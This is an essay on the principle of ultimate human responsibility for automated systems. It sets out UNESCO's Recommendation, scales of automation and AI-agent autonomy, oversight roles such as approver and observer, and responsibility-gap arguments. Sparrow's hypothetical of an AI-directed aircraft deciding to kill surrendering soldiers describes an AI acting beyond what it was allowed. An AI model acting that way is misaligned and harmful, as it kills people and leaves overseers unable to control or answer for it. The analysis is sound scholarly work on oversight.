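# Ultimate human responsibility as a limit on machine autonomy, and how work is divided between people and automated systems

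## What the principle says and the terms it depends on

Ultimate human responsibility is the principle that people remain responsible for what an automated system does, however much of the work the system takes over. Legislators, professional bodies and armed forces have adopted versions of it, generally as a limit on machines. A system may sort, score, steer or recommend, but people must keep some part in the process. It is less clear whether they must make each decision, be able to step in, or answer for the result afterwards. Each of these would place very different requirements on an office, a car or a weapon.

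UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) states the principle that "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". All 193 member states adopted the text, according to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, published by the New Zealand National Commission for UNESCO. Member states apply it voluntarily.

### What people may hand over

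The sentence comes from paragraph 36, in a passage on human oversight. People may choose to rely on AI systems "for reasons of efficacy", and they may cede control "in limited contexts", so long as the decision to cede it remains theirs. The clause about responsibility comes next, followed by a warning: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." Under this text, a person can therefore hand over control and still hold the responsibility.

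Paragraph 26, on proportionality, is stricter. Where a decision could have effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse, or could be a matter of life and death, "final human determination should apply". UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) recommended this only in life-and-death cases. The adopted text also describes humans as sometimes choosing to rely on AI, rather than needing to, and adds the sentence on life and death to paragraph 36. These changes all give people a larger role in decisions. However, paragraph 36 gives no test for what counts as a "limited context", and "as a rule" allows exceptions without specifying any.

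Under paragraph 35, states should ensure that responsibility can always be traced to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". A company or a ministry is a legal entity, so the "human" in human responsibility can be an institution. Paragraph 42 places liability on "AI actors" according to their role. UNESCO defines that term broadly to include researchers, programmers, companies, public bodies and end-users, and does not rank them.

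The principle does rule out holding the machine responsible. Paragraph 68 advises states against giving AI systems legal personality, the status that lets a company own property, sue and owe damages. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records a strong consensus for this among the negotiating states, who saw it as a way to uphold human oversight. Japan asked them to leave the question open, because there was no international agreement on it and it might matter later. The advice currently matches the law. Tort law, which governs compensation for harm, treats AI systems as objects, as it does dogs, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that they cannot bear responsibility for the damage they cause.

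The phrase "can never" probably covers two claims, because states would hardly need rules to keep responsibility with humans if it could not leave them. One claim is that a machine cannot take over responsibility from a person, because a machine is not the kind of thing that bears it. The other is that some person should always be responsible, though it is possible for nobody to be. With a car or a gun, we usually hold the operator responsible, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) observes, but an autonomous AI system may have no operator. In that case, perhaps nobody meets the conditions for moral responsibility, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Paragraph 35 makes sense as a guard against that outcome.

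### Who does the work, who decides, who answers

In a hypothetical benefits office, one officer and an automated system handle 400 applications a day. The system reads each form, checks it against tax and housing records, and produces a decision to grant or refuse, with a matching letter.

The system does nearly all the work, which is automation in the ordinary sense of a machine doing a function that a person did or could do. Who decides depends on office procedure. If no letter leaves without the officer's approval, she decides, at least formally, but if the letters go out at five o'clock unless she has stopped them, the system decides and she has a veto. Who answers for the decision is a separate matter. When an applicant asks why her claim failed, the right person to ask may be the officer, the head of the office or somebody at the ministry, and that person may never have opened the file.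 Government worked this way long before computers, with ministers answering in parliament for thousands of decisions they neither made nor saw.

People who write about automation often describe the human role in decisions in terms of a loop. A human *in the loop* approves each action, a human *on the loop* watches and can stop the system, and a human *out of the loop* takes no part once somebody has started it. These terms are a rough measure of a machine's autonomy, meaning how far it selects and carries out actions without a person deciding or approving them. Engineers have built much finer scales. None of the three positions determines who is responsible for what the system does.

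### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" is itself an ambiguous word. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a drunken sea captain to pull its meanings apart, and *Hart on Responsibility* counts four of them: role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) sets out, has five, among them "virtue responsibility", or how trustworthy a person or organisation is. The distinctions that matter most for automated systems are these:

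| Concept | The question | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | What brought the outcome about? | A misread payslip led to a refusal |
| Role responsibility | Whose duty was it to see to this? | The officer's job includes reading appeals |
| Moral responsibility | Who deserves praise or blame? | The officer noticed that the system was losing medical letters, and kept quiet |
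| Legal responsibility (liability) | Who must pay or face punishment? | The agency owes arrears even if nobody was careless |
| Answerability | Who owes an explanation and a justification? | The head of the office must tell the applicant why her claim failed |
| Authority | Who has the recognised power to make or change the decision? | The officer can reverse a refusal |

Authority is not a kind of responsibility, but it has a lot to do with whether holding someone responsible is fair.

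Writers disagree about how these depend on one another, especially about the role of causation. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) makes causal responsibility a necessary condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability. *What's my role?* (2024) allows for vicarious responsibility, which a person can bear without having contributed to the harm. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives the examples of a captain, who is responsible for everything that happens on the ship, and a parent, who is responsible for a child's behaviour. These exceptions matter because the people who might hold "ultimate" responsibility are usually far removed from the decision. The head of the benefits office did nothing to the application that failed. She could still be called a cause because she installed the system, but so could the supplier, the minister and whoever wrote the eligibility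 rules. Such indirect causation does not single anyone out, so responsibility has to be assigned by role and authority.

Accounts of responsibility differ on whether a person must answer for something she had no chance to prevent. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, attributes to Hart, and to Aristotle before him, the view that we are answerable for our actions if we can understand the considerations that bear on them and can control our own behaviour. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes and rejects a further condition proposed by the philosopher Shoemaker, that the person must also have had the opportunity, in the situation at hand, to respond to the reasons against what she was doing. On his view, no one is answerable for a harm that nobody could have foreseen, and the officer who never saw a faulty refusal does not have to answer for it.

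*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* replies by separating two senses of opportunity. An overseer may have had no chance to catch a particular harm but still have had a standing opportunity to take precautions. On this view, the standing opportunity makes her answerable even if she did all that her role required, so answerability resembles strict liability in law, which does not depend on fault. The argument is persuasive for someone who can take precautions, such as changing the rules, slowing the system down or switching it off, but much weaker for an officer who can do none of these. If the reply is right, answerability depends on authority, and in many offices the answerable person will be whoever can alter the system, not the officer.

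### A machine's autonomy and a person's

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018) objects to calling machines autonomous, partly because the word suggests that they might also be responsible. The Group, an independent body that advises the President of the European Commission, starts from the philosophical meaning of autonomy as a person's capacity to set her own norms and choose her own ends. This requires self-awareness and acting on one's own reasons and values. The Group holds that only human beings have this capacity, so applying the term to artefacts is "somewhat of a misnomer". It concedes that the term has become established as a label for the highest degree of automation and of independence from people.

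A system can be highly autonomous in the engineering sense without being autonomous at all in the philosophical sense. For example, a benefits system may issue 400 letters with nobody watching, but it did not choose the eligibility rules and has no view on whether they are just.

From this the Group concludes that moral responsibility, "in whatever sense", cannot shift to technology. The senses it lists are causality, the obligations to give an account and to compensate, praise and blame, and the duties of social roles. Causality does not belong on that list, since a system that misreads a payslip is plainly a cause of the refusal. The entry on roles needs qualifying, since *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* accepts that AI systems have tasks but denies that they have moral or legal duties. The rest of the conclusion seems sound for a system like the one in the benefits office, though the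 Group gives no argument for its claim that only a human being could be autonomous in the full sense.

The point about the word "autonomy" also does not limit how much a machine may do. A system with no moral autonomy could issue every letter, as long as some person or institution was responsible for them. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies bases its limit on a different premise, human dignity, which in its view makes it wrong to decide about people the way one decides about objects or data.

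### Three readings of one sentence

Paragraph 36 sets a different rule depending on what "ultimate" means. The word might mean last in time, highest in command, or the point where a complaint must stop being passed on.

On the *decision reading*, a person must make or approve each consequential decision. In a statement carried by Euro Security, Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, said of the German Ethics Council's position, "We insist that humans continue to have the last word." The "final human determination" in paragraph 26 also fits this reading. In the benefits office, the officer would have to make or approve the decision on all 400 applications, which leaves her 72 seconds for each over an eight-hour day without a break. If a fair reading of a file takes ten minutes, she can get through 48 a day, and the office needs more than eight officers.

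The *supervision reading* requires a person who can monitor the system and intervene. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies comes close to this when it says humans should "ultimately remain in control, and thus be morally responsible", which bases responsibility on control. The officer can now be on the loop. She needs a running view of the refusals, a delay before letters take effect so she can still stop them, and the power to hold back a batch. She might read twenty files closely, which takes her over three hours, and watch the totals for the rest. She could easily miss a single wrong refusal, which is acceptable under this reading.

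On the *answerability reading*, an identified person or institution must answer for the outcome, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Paragraphs 35, 42 and 68 are mostly about this. The office could comply even if the officer took no part in the decision, but it would need records good enough to reconstruct any refusal, and somebody with the standing to explain and correct it. Paragraph 38 describes such a person, a "designated staff member" to whom people can make submissions and who can review and correct the decision. Printing the officer's name at the foot of each letter would not be enough. The European Group worried about people who serve as moral "crumple zones", there only to absorb liability, and an officer who signs for a system she can't question or change is in that position.

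A ministry could run any of these three offices and quote paragraph 36 in its defence. The rest of the Recommendation narrows the choice somewhat. It calls for someone to be answerable in every case. For welfare systems, it also calls for oversight authorities to monitor the social and economic effects, which they could do for the system as a whole without looking at individual files. It reserves the human decision for cases that are grave or hard to undo, so the choice depends largely on whether refusing a benefit is hard to undo. An appeal can restore the money, with arrears, but not a tenancy the applicant lost while waiting. An office that took paragraph 26 seriously would probably want its officer to decide the refusals of people already behind on their rent, even if it left changes of address to the machine.

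## Degrees of autonomy as ways of dividing a task

Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which parts of a task go to people and which to machines. An office does this when it leaves changes of address to the machine and difficult refusals to its officer. The subject goes back to a 1951 report on air traffic control. Almost every study in the field still begins by discussing that report, according to *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011).

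### Fitts's list and the objection to it

Paul Fitts of Ohio State University and nine other psychologists wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951) for the board planning new air traffic control equipment in the United States. One part deals with the "division of responsibility between men and machines". "Responsibility" here means work to be done, not blame or answerability.

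The group listed eleven functions. They thought people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and applying force precisely, doing repetitive tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list means that each function should go to whoever performs it better. In the benefits office, the system would calculate an applicant's weekly income, and the officer would judge whether two people at the same address live as a couple.

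The Fitts list sets only a weak limit on what machines are given to do. The group compared people only with "present-day machines" and added that nobody could foresee what later ones would do. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could cite machine learning as a form of inductive reasoning, and computers that surpassed people at chess and, in some circumstances, at recognising faces. Each such advance moves an entry from the human column to the machine column. Fitts wrote in 1962 that if we can't build a machine to match a person at some function, this only shows our ignorance of psychology, and he called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". The list gives no reason to keep a person in a decision that a machine makes better, so anyone who wants a person there needs an argument that does not depend on performance.

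Researchers still use the list, however. *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) returns to it in a study of a physical task that a person and a robot do together.

Dekker and Woods criticized the list for a different reason in their 2002 paper, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* The title refers to the list's nickname, "men are better at, machines are better at". According to de Winter and Dodou, the paper argues that designers who follow the list assume a machine can take over a function without changing the rest of the work, an assumption critics call the substitution myth. Dekker and Woods denied that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. Dekker later added that exploiting a strength of computers "creates new human strengths and weaknesses", often in ways nobody anticipated.

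The benefits office shows how automating part of a job can add new tasks to it. Before the system arrived, the officer read the files herself, and because most were ordinary, she learned what an ordinary file looks like. Now that the system reads the forms, she has to spot a wrong refusal among hundreds of files she hasn't opened, with less and less recent experience of ordinary ones. She also has to explain to applicants a calculation she did not make. Nobody assigned her these tasks, which arose when the office automated the reading.

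Dekker and Woods concluded that designers should stop asking who does what and ask instead how to turn automated systems into "team players". De Winter and Dodou reply that this advice is hard to test and does not help an engineer decide whether to automate a given function. Their reply is fair, since somebody still has to decide whether the system sends the letter. But they defend the Fitts list as a theory that explains which functions designers have automated, and concede that it does not aim to guide engineering decisions. A ministry about to buy a system needs such guidance, and it would do well to count the new jobs that automation creates as well as those it removes.

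The 1951 report was more cautious than its reputation suggests. It expressed doubt that people could successfully monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they broke down. In the foreword, the committee's chairman, Morris Viteles, expected readers to dispute the view that people are "extremely poor monitors of machines", and thought research could settle the matter. If the view is right, it is a problem for the supervision reading, which depends on someone watching the machine.

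Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, divides work between people and machines according to how much uncertainty it involves. She borrows the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between behaviour based on trained skill, on rules and on knowledge, and adds expertise as the highest level. Machines do well at skill-based and rule-based tasks when their sensors are reliable and there is little uncertainty, and people become more useful as uncertainty grows. The same function can therefore go to a person or the system, depending on the case. A system can work out income from three clean payslips by applying rules, but a market trader with cash takings and an unfinished divorce needs somebody who has seen such files before. Some of her examples of tasks that are difficult for computers have dated, but the principle does not rely on them.

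### Ten levels and four stages

Fitts's group also sketched four possible roles for air traffic controllers, ranging from primary control aided by good displays to fully automatic control. Sheridan and Verplank of MIT published a much finer scale in a 1978 technical report on undersea teleoperators, which are machines that people operate from a distance. The table summarizes the scale's ten levels, following the later version that Cummings reproduces, and gives an example of each from the benefits office.

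| Level | What the computer does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer reads the form and decides |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | A screen lists every outcome the rules allow |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen offers full or partial payment |
| 4 | Recommends one | The screen shows "refuse", and the officer writes the decision |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves | The officer clicks, and the letter goes out |
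| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | The letter goes out at five o'clock unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The letter goes out, and she receives a copy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The letter goes out, and she can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and determines by itself whether to inform the person | She sees only the letters that the system flags |
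| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The letters go out, and she has no access to them |

The steps between levels are not equal. Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of doing nothing. If the officer goes home sick at level 5, 400 applicants wait for an answer, but at level 6 the system sends 400 letters she has not read. From level 7 upwards, she has no say before the system acts, and the levels differ only in what she learns afterwards. The scale therefore combines two separate matters, who has the authority to decide and who is informed.

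The three readings of ultimate human responsibility allow different levels of autonomy. The decision reading allows levels up to 5. The supervision reading also allows level 6, and perhaps level 7 if the officer can reverse a letter and hold back the next batch. The answerability reading allows every level, but at levels 9 and 10 the answerable person would lack the facts needed to explain a refusal unless the office kept independent records.

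In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work of a system into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. The ten levels then apply to each stage and not only to the choice of a decision. A plausible benefits system might look like this:

| Stage | What happens to an application | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The system fetches the tax and housing records, and the officer can look up which ones it used | 8 |
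| Analysing it | The system calculates weekly income and displays the figure | 7 |
| Selecting a decision | The system recommends a grant or a refusal, and the officer decides | 4 |
| Acting | The letter goes out at five o'clock unless she withdraws it | 6 |

A supplier could describe this product as level 4, because a person decides, and a critic could describe it as level 8, because nobody chooses which records it reads. Each would be right about a different stage. Ten levels at each of four stages give 10,000 possible combinations, many of them senseless, and a single level can't distinguish between them.

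The early stages can determine the outcome before the officer sees the case. Suppose the income limit is £350 a week. An applicant earns £600 a fortnight, or £300 a week, but the system reads her payslip as weekly. The officer sees an income of £600 and a recommendation to refuse, so she refuses. The officer made the decision herself, and it was correct for the figure she saw, but the mistake happened during the analysis, which nobody was checking. Lowering the automation of the decision stage from level 4 to level 1 would not help, because she would compare the same wrong figure with the same limit. Showing her the payslip next to the figure might help. A rule that a person must decide will therefore achieve little if it covers only the decision stage.

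### Roles for the user of an AI agent

Newer scales deal with AI agents, programs that use an AI model to act in an environment such as a web browser. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to operate without the user's involvement. They describe five levels by the role left to the user.

To show how the degrees of autonomy differ, the example keeps the agent's abilities and the request the same. The agent can operate a computer's graphical interface, browse the web, run code and write documents. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

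At level 1 the user is an *operator*. She plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when she asks, and completes lines of code. At level 2 she is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work. She might give it the reading and keep the data analysis, and she can take over its part at any time. At level 3 she is a *consultant*. The agent plans and carries out the work, asking her which literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable. She can pause it and request changes, but she may have no way to take over directly.

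At level 4 the user is an *approver*, and the agent contacts her only when it can't continue alone, for example when it needs a password or her consent to a consequential action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes the user at level 5 as an *observer* who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. She can't correct the agent's course.

This scale describes the user's powers in more detail than Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels do. Its levels 2 and 3, for instance, differ largely in whether the user can take over the work or only ask the agent to change it. In Sheridan and Verplank's table, a person who can edit a recommendation line by line and one who can only accept or reject it might both be at level 5.

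Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a less capable one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it processes figures all day without supervision.

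The argument is sound for restraint, since developers can make even a very capable agent stop and ask. It is less convincing for weak agents, because developers can let one run alone, but its errors will soon make that choice look like a mistake. The test that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes for assigning levels makes it harder to separate autonomy from capability. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If it reaches the required success rate, they class it as level 5, and if it fails, they add help step by step until it succeeds. An agent that stops because its developers made it wait for approval will fail the first run, but so will an agent that stops because it is stuck. The test could give both the same level, and the evaluators would have to read the design or the logs to tell which agent was restrained and which was incapable.

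Feng and colleagues define "user" to include other AI agents, so an agent at the approver level might get all its approvals from a machine. A user's approval is a human's approval only if someone makes sure the user is a person. Developers also choose which role to offer the user, but not how the user fills it. The paper lists "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers as an open problem, and an agent whose user approves everything without looking works much like one at level 5.

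### Comparing the scales and granting permission

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, sort scales of agent autonomy by whether they grade the tasks the agent performs, the agent's role, or the user's role. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's 2025 scale, which adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation, grades tasks. Morris and colleagues' 2023 scale grades the agent's role, and Feng and colleagues' scale grades the user's.

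| Level | Tasks performed (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Agent's role (Morris and colleagues) | User's role (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One automated task | Tool | Operator |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with a person ready to take control | Consultant | Collaborator |
| 3 | Most tasks, with human input on critical points | Collaborator | Consultant |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Expert | Approver |
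| 5 | All tasks, without oversight | Agent | Observer |

The two scales use the same numbers for different divisions of work. At level 3 on Morris and colleagues' scale, the person and the AI are equal partners, whereas at level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent leads and consults the person. The word "consultant" also refers to the machine on one scale and to the human on the other. A contract that promised "level 3 autonomy" without naming a scale would not make clear who was in charge.

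Lassiter and Bent also include a four-level scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which the system only makes recommendations, acts with approval, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement. These correspond roughly to levels 4, 5, 6 and 10 in the older table. The OECD scale is easier to use, but it drops the distinctions among levels 7 to 10. Those levels differ in what a person finds out after the system acts, and someone who has to answer for a decision depends on that information.

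None of these scales settles which level a particular system should have. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, propose a procedure for this, which they developed at the oil company ExxonMobil. They compare an AI agent with an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a manager's approval. Each system receives two grades. One is for capability, from C1, for a model that recognises patterns when somebody calls on it, to C5, for a system able to run an entire operation. The other is for the autonomy that the company allows:

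- **A1:** The agent does a single, limited task when a person calls on it.
- **A2:** It gives advice, and people take all the actions.
- **A3:** It carries out a series of steps under supervision. Its actions need approval, a way to reverse them, or some other safeguard.
- **A4:** It pursues a goal within fixed constraints, and nobody approves the individual steps.
- **A5:** It acts on delegated authority, within policies that people set beforehand.

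Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which sets an upper limit, and then ask whether the risk at a given level of permission is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the system needs a redesign. Reviewers grade the system as a whole because several agents with limited abilities can do more together than any of them can alone.

ExxonMobil gave two of its systems less autonomy than they were capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 for capability, but it runs at autonomy level A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It is rated C3 and runs at A2, so it only gives advice. The data system has more autonomy because staff can check its output against known facts and reverse its repairs. In the oil field,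 they have no independent way to verify the advice, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

This suggests that an organisation can use the distinction, but it doesn't show that doing so prevents harm. The writers assess their own company's systems and leave evaluating the framework to future work. They may also underestimate the risks of systems that only give advice. They say that keeping the oil field system at A2 keeps accountability "squarely with the human decision-maker", who can catch a flawed recommendation. But the officer with the misread payslip was also only getting advice. If engineers can't check the system's conclusions independently, signing off on those conclusions doesn't make them any safer.

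Their upper limit also suits AI agents better than machines in general. A C1 system may operate at A1 at most, meaning it acts only when a person calls on it. An airbag detects a crash and does no planning, so it would probably count as C1, but it would be useless if the driver had to switch it on during the collision. Some machines can safely act on their own because they do one simple, thoroughly tested thing.

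### High automation with high human control

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020), which also uses airbags as an example, rejects the idea of a single scale of automation. Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects that Sheridan and Verplank's levels led designers to expect every gain in automation to reduce human control. He finds the same assumption in the levels of driving automation. His scheme puts automation on one axis and human control on the other, so a system can be high or low on each.

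Airbags, pacemakers and anti-lock brakes have high automation and low human control, which is appropriate because nobody could react in time. Riding a bicycle and playing the piano have high human control and little automation, which is how people want them. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both. For most complicated tasks, Shneiderman wants designers to aim for both high automation and high human control. Surgical robots, one of his examples, let a surgeon make more precise cuts in places that are hard to reach.

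Cummings describes a case that supports this view. In 2009 a US Airways captain had to choose between landing in the Hudson River and trying for a nearby airport, and he chose the river. The Airbus's flight control system trimmed the aircraft, calculated the ideal gliding speed and adjusted the pitch, all of which pilots find hard to do by hand, and a single button sealed the aircraft for landing on water. The captain made the decision himself, and the automation helped him carry it out.

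A defender of the ladder could answer that this only shows the need for the four stages. The captain selected the decision and the machine did much of the acting, so control and automation were high at different stages. For any single decision at a particular moment, there does seem to be a trade-off, because the letter either can or can't go out without the officer's approval. That reply works for the authority to approve, but control involves more than approval. Two benefits offices could both be at level 5. In one, the officer sees a recommendation and a button. In the other, she sees the payslip next to the calculated income, can correct the figure and watch the result change, and can hold back every similar case. The machine does as much work in both, and nothing goes out without the officer's approval in either, but she has far more control in the second office, a difference the levels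 don't capture.

Shneiderman gives no measure for either axis of his scheme, which leaves the meaning of "automation" ambiguous. He places the land mine low on automation, presumably because it is a simple device. Yet a mine explodes without a person deciding or approving anything at the time, which would put it at level 10 on the older scale. The mine has little automation if the term means how sophisticated the machinery is, but a great deal if it means how far the device acts without a person. The scheme appears to mix capability with autonomy, which Feng and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues try to separate.

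He also does not think more human control is always better. He warns against excessive automation, citing the Boeing 737 MAX, where the manual did not describe the automated system involved and the pilots had no training in how to override it. But he approves of devices that take control away, such as the landing gear sensor that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until it detects that the aircraft is on the ground. A principle that only told designers to maximise human control would remove that safeguard.

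Shneiderman also disagrees with Dekker and Woods, who wanted automated systems to be team players. He denies that computers are teammates. His wording is safer for questions of responsibility, since a machine cannot take a share of the blame as a human teammate can. But the coordination that Dekker and Woods wanted is still necessary, because an officer needs to know what the system has done and what it will do next.

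The levels have been criticized as a plan for development. Shneiderman quotes a 2012 US Defense Science Board report that called them "unproductive" for that purpose, and he notes that Sheridan himself was surprised, in 2000, by how seriously people had taken them. Cummings defends them more modestly, saying that nobody intended them as rigid design criteria but that they gave engineers a language for comparing designs. That seems about right, though the language needs additions before it can be used in a law or a contract.

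### What a level leaves out

A level does not indicate how serious a decision's consequences are. At level 6, the officer has the same veto over a change of address as over a refusal that could make a tenant lose her home. For this reason, Shneiderman treats film recommendations, medical or financial advice, and life-critical devices as separate classes.

The levels also leave out reversibility, which affects how much control a person has at a given level. At level 7, the officer learns of each letter after it has gone out. That notice lets her prevent harm only if she can still cancel a refusal before the applicant loses anything. Whether people can undo an action depends partly on preparation. Shneiderman notes that when trading algorithms caused sudden crashes on financial markets, managers could often repair the damage if they had adequate logs of the trades. Zheng and colleagues build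 reversibility into A3, and their examples show that it varies greatly with the setting. A coding agent's change to stored source code is easy to reverse, while a command to an industrial chemical process is not.

Duration is harder to fit into these levels. An older definition from robotics, which Feng and colleagues cite, describes autonomy as operating without a human operator "for a protracted period of time", but their own levels don't specify a duration. An agent that asks for approval every ten minutes and one that asks every ten hours could both be at level 4. Similarly, the scale limits the time for a veto at level 6 but doesn't specify the limit. If all 400 letters are ready at four o'clock and go out at five, the officer has nine seconds for each. Extending the deadline by a week would help her with a difficult file or a bad day, but she would still have at most 72 seconds per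 letter on average, because another 400 arrive every day.

Finally, a system's level of autonomy does not show who chose it. UNESCO's Recommendation lets people cede control as long as the decision to do so remains theirs, but "people" could mean several parties. In the research example from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the user of a level 4 agent can specify beforehand which actions need her approval. At ExxonMobil, the company decides. De Winter and Dodou describe some designs in which the machine switches tasks between person and computer as the person's workload changes. The human choice is then the rule for switching, which the operator may never have seen.

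In the benefits office, a supplier might deliver the system with refusals set to level 6. The head of the office might leave the setting unchanged, and the officer might have no access to it. An applicant who wants to know why a refusal went out without the officer reading it should then ask the head of the office, who could have changed the setting to level 5.

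## Why human responsibility is held to limit autonomy

Suppose that nobody in the benefits office, not even its head, could have prevented a wrong refusal or seen it coming. The applicant would then have no one to ask, and it would be hard to say what human responsibility for the decision amounted to. Some philosophers conclude that machines must not do too much on their own. Their argument has four premises:

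1. Someone must be answerable for every grave decision.
2. Only people, or institutions made up of people, can be answerable.
3. Being answerable for an outcome requires some control over it and some ability to foresee it.
4. Beyond some degree of machine autonomy, nobody has enough of either.

If all four premises are true, a machine that makes grave decisions must stay below that degree of autonomy. The premises do not specify the degree, and they do not limit machines that make trivial decisions.

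### Learning machines and robot weapons

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes what happens to responsibility when machines learn. Matthias assumes that a person can justly be held responsible only for what she controls, which means she knows the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, because she can use it to predict what the machine will do. Someone who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, since candles do not normally explode.

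A manufacturer cannot write a manual that predicts what a machine will do if it keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and the code correct, and that the vehicle relied on experience it gained after landing. In another of his cases, a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach a minimum, but a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors as it learns.

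Matthias describes the loss of control as gradual. A programmer who writes every line of a conventional program can inspect and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, and its makers can only infer what that is by testing the network. If it keeps learning in use, the test results also go out of date. Many current AI models keep the same weights between releases, so their makers can at least test the version people will use. The argument is weaker for these models than for the lift, although no set of tests covers every case.

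Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. In his example, an aircraft directed by an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knew the soldiers were surrendering and had a reason to kill them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

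Sparrow gives two reasons not to hold the programmers responsible when an autonomous weapon chooses a wrong target. They may have warned the army that this could happen, in which case the army accepted the risk. More importantly, the more a system learns from experience, the less its choices reflect the programmers' work. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents whose children have left home. Commanding officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts that they can answer in the same way for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He argues that they cannot do so for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because their orders influence what it does without determining it. The machine cannot be held responsible either, because nobody can punish it.

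Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make their own decisions, so the adults who send them to fight do not fully control them, yet the children understand too little to deserve punishment. He expects autonomous weapons to remain in this middle position for the foreseeable future. Using them would therefore be unfair either to the people they might kill or to an officer blamed for something beyond his control.

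Matthias does not share Sparrow's conclusion that people should refrain from using the machines. He thinks society needs them for work such as traffic control and medical diagnosis, and that morality and law will have to find a way to deal with the gap. The two largely agree about control, but they differ over whether having someone to hold responsible is important enough to give up a useful machine, which is a disagreement about the first premise.

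### Gaps that might be welcome

Sparrow argues that respect for enemies requires someone to answer for their deaths. Killing them when nobody accepts responsibility, he says, treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and the reasons for the killing. Courts also need to identify a perpetrator to prosecute war crimes. Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

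Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. A doctor with the time and equipment to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, might choose by estimating how many years of healthy life each would gain, but her obligation to the other patient would remain. Danaher takes this point from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. If I am unsure whether my wedding was on a Friday or a Saturday, a calendar removes the false belief completely, but if I want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, I will still want New York after choosing Aruba.

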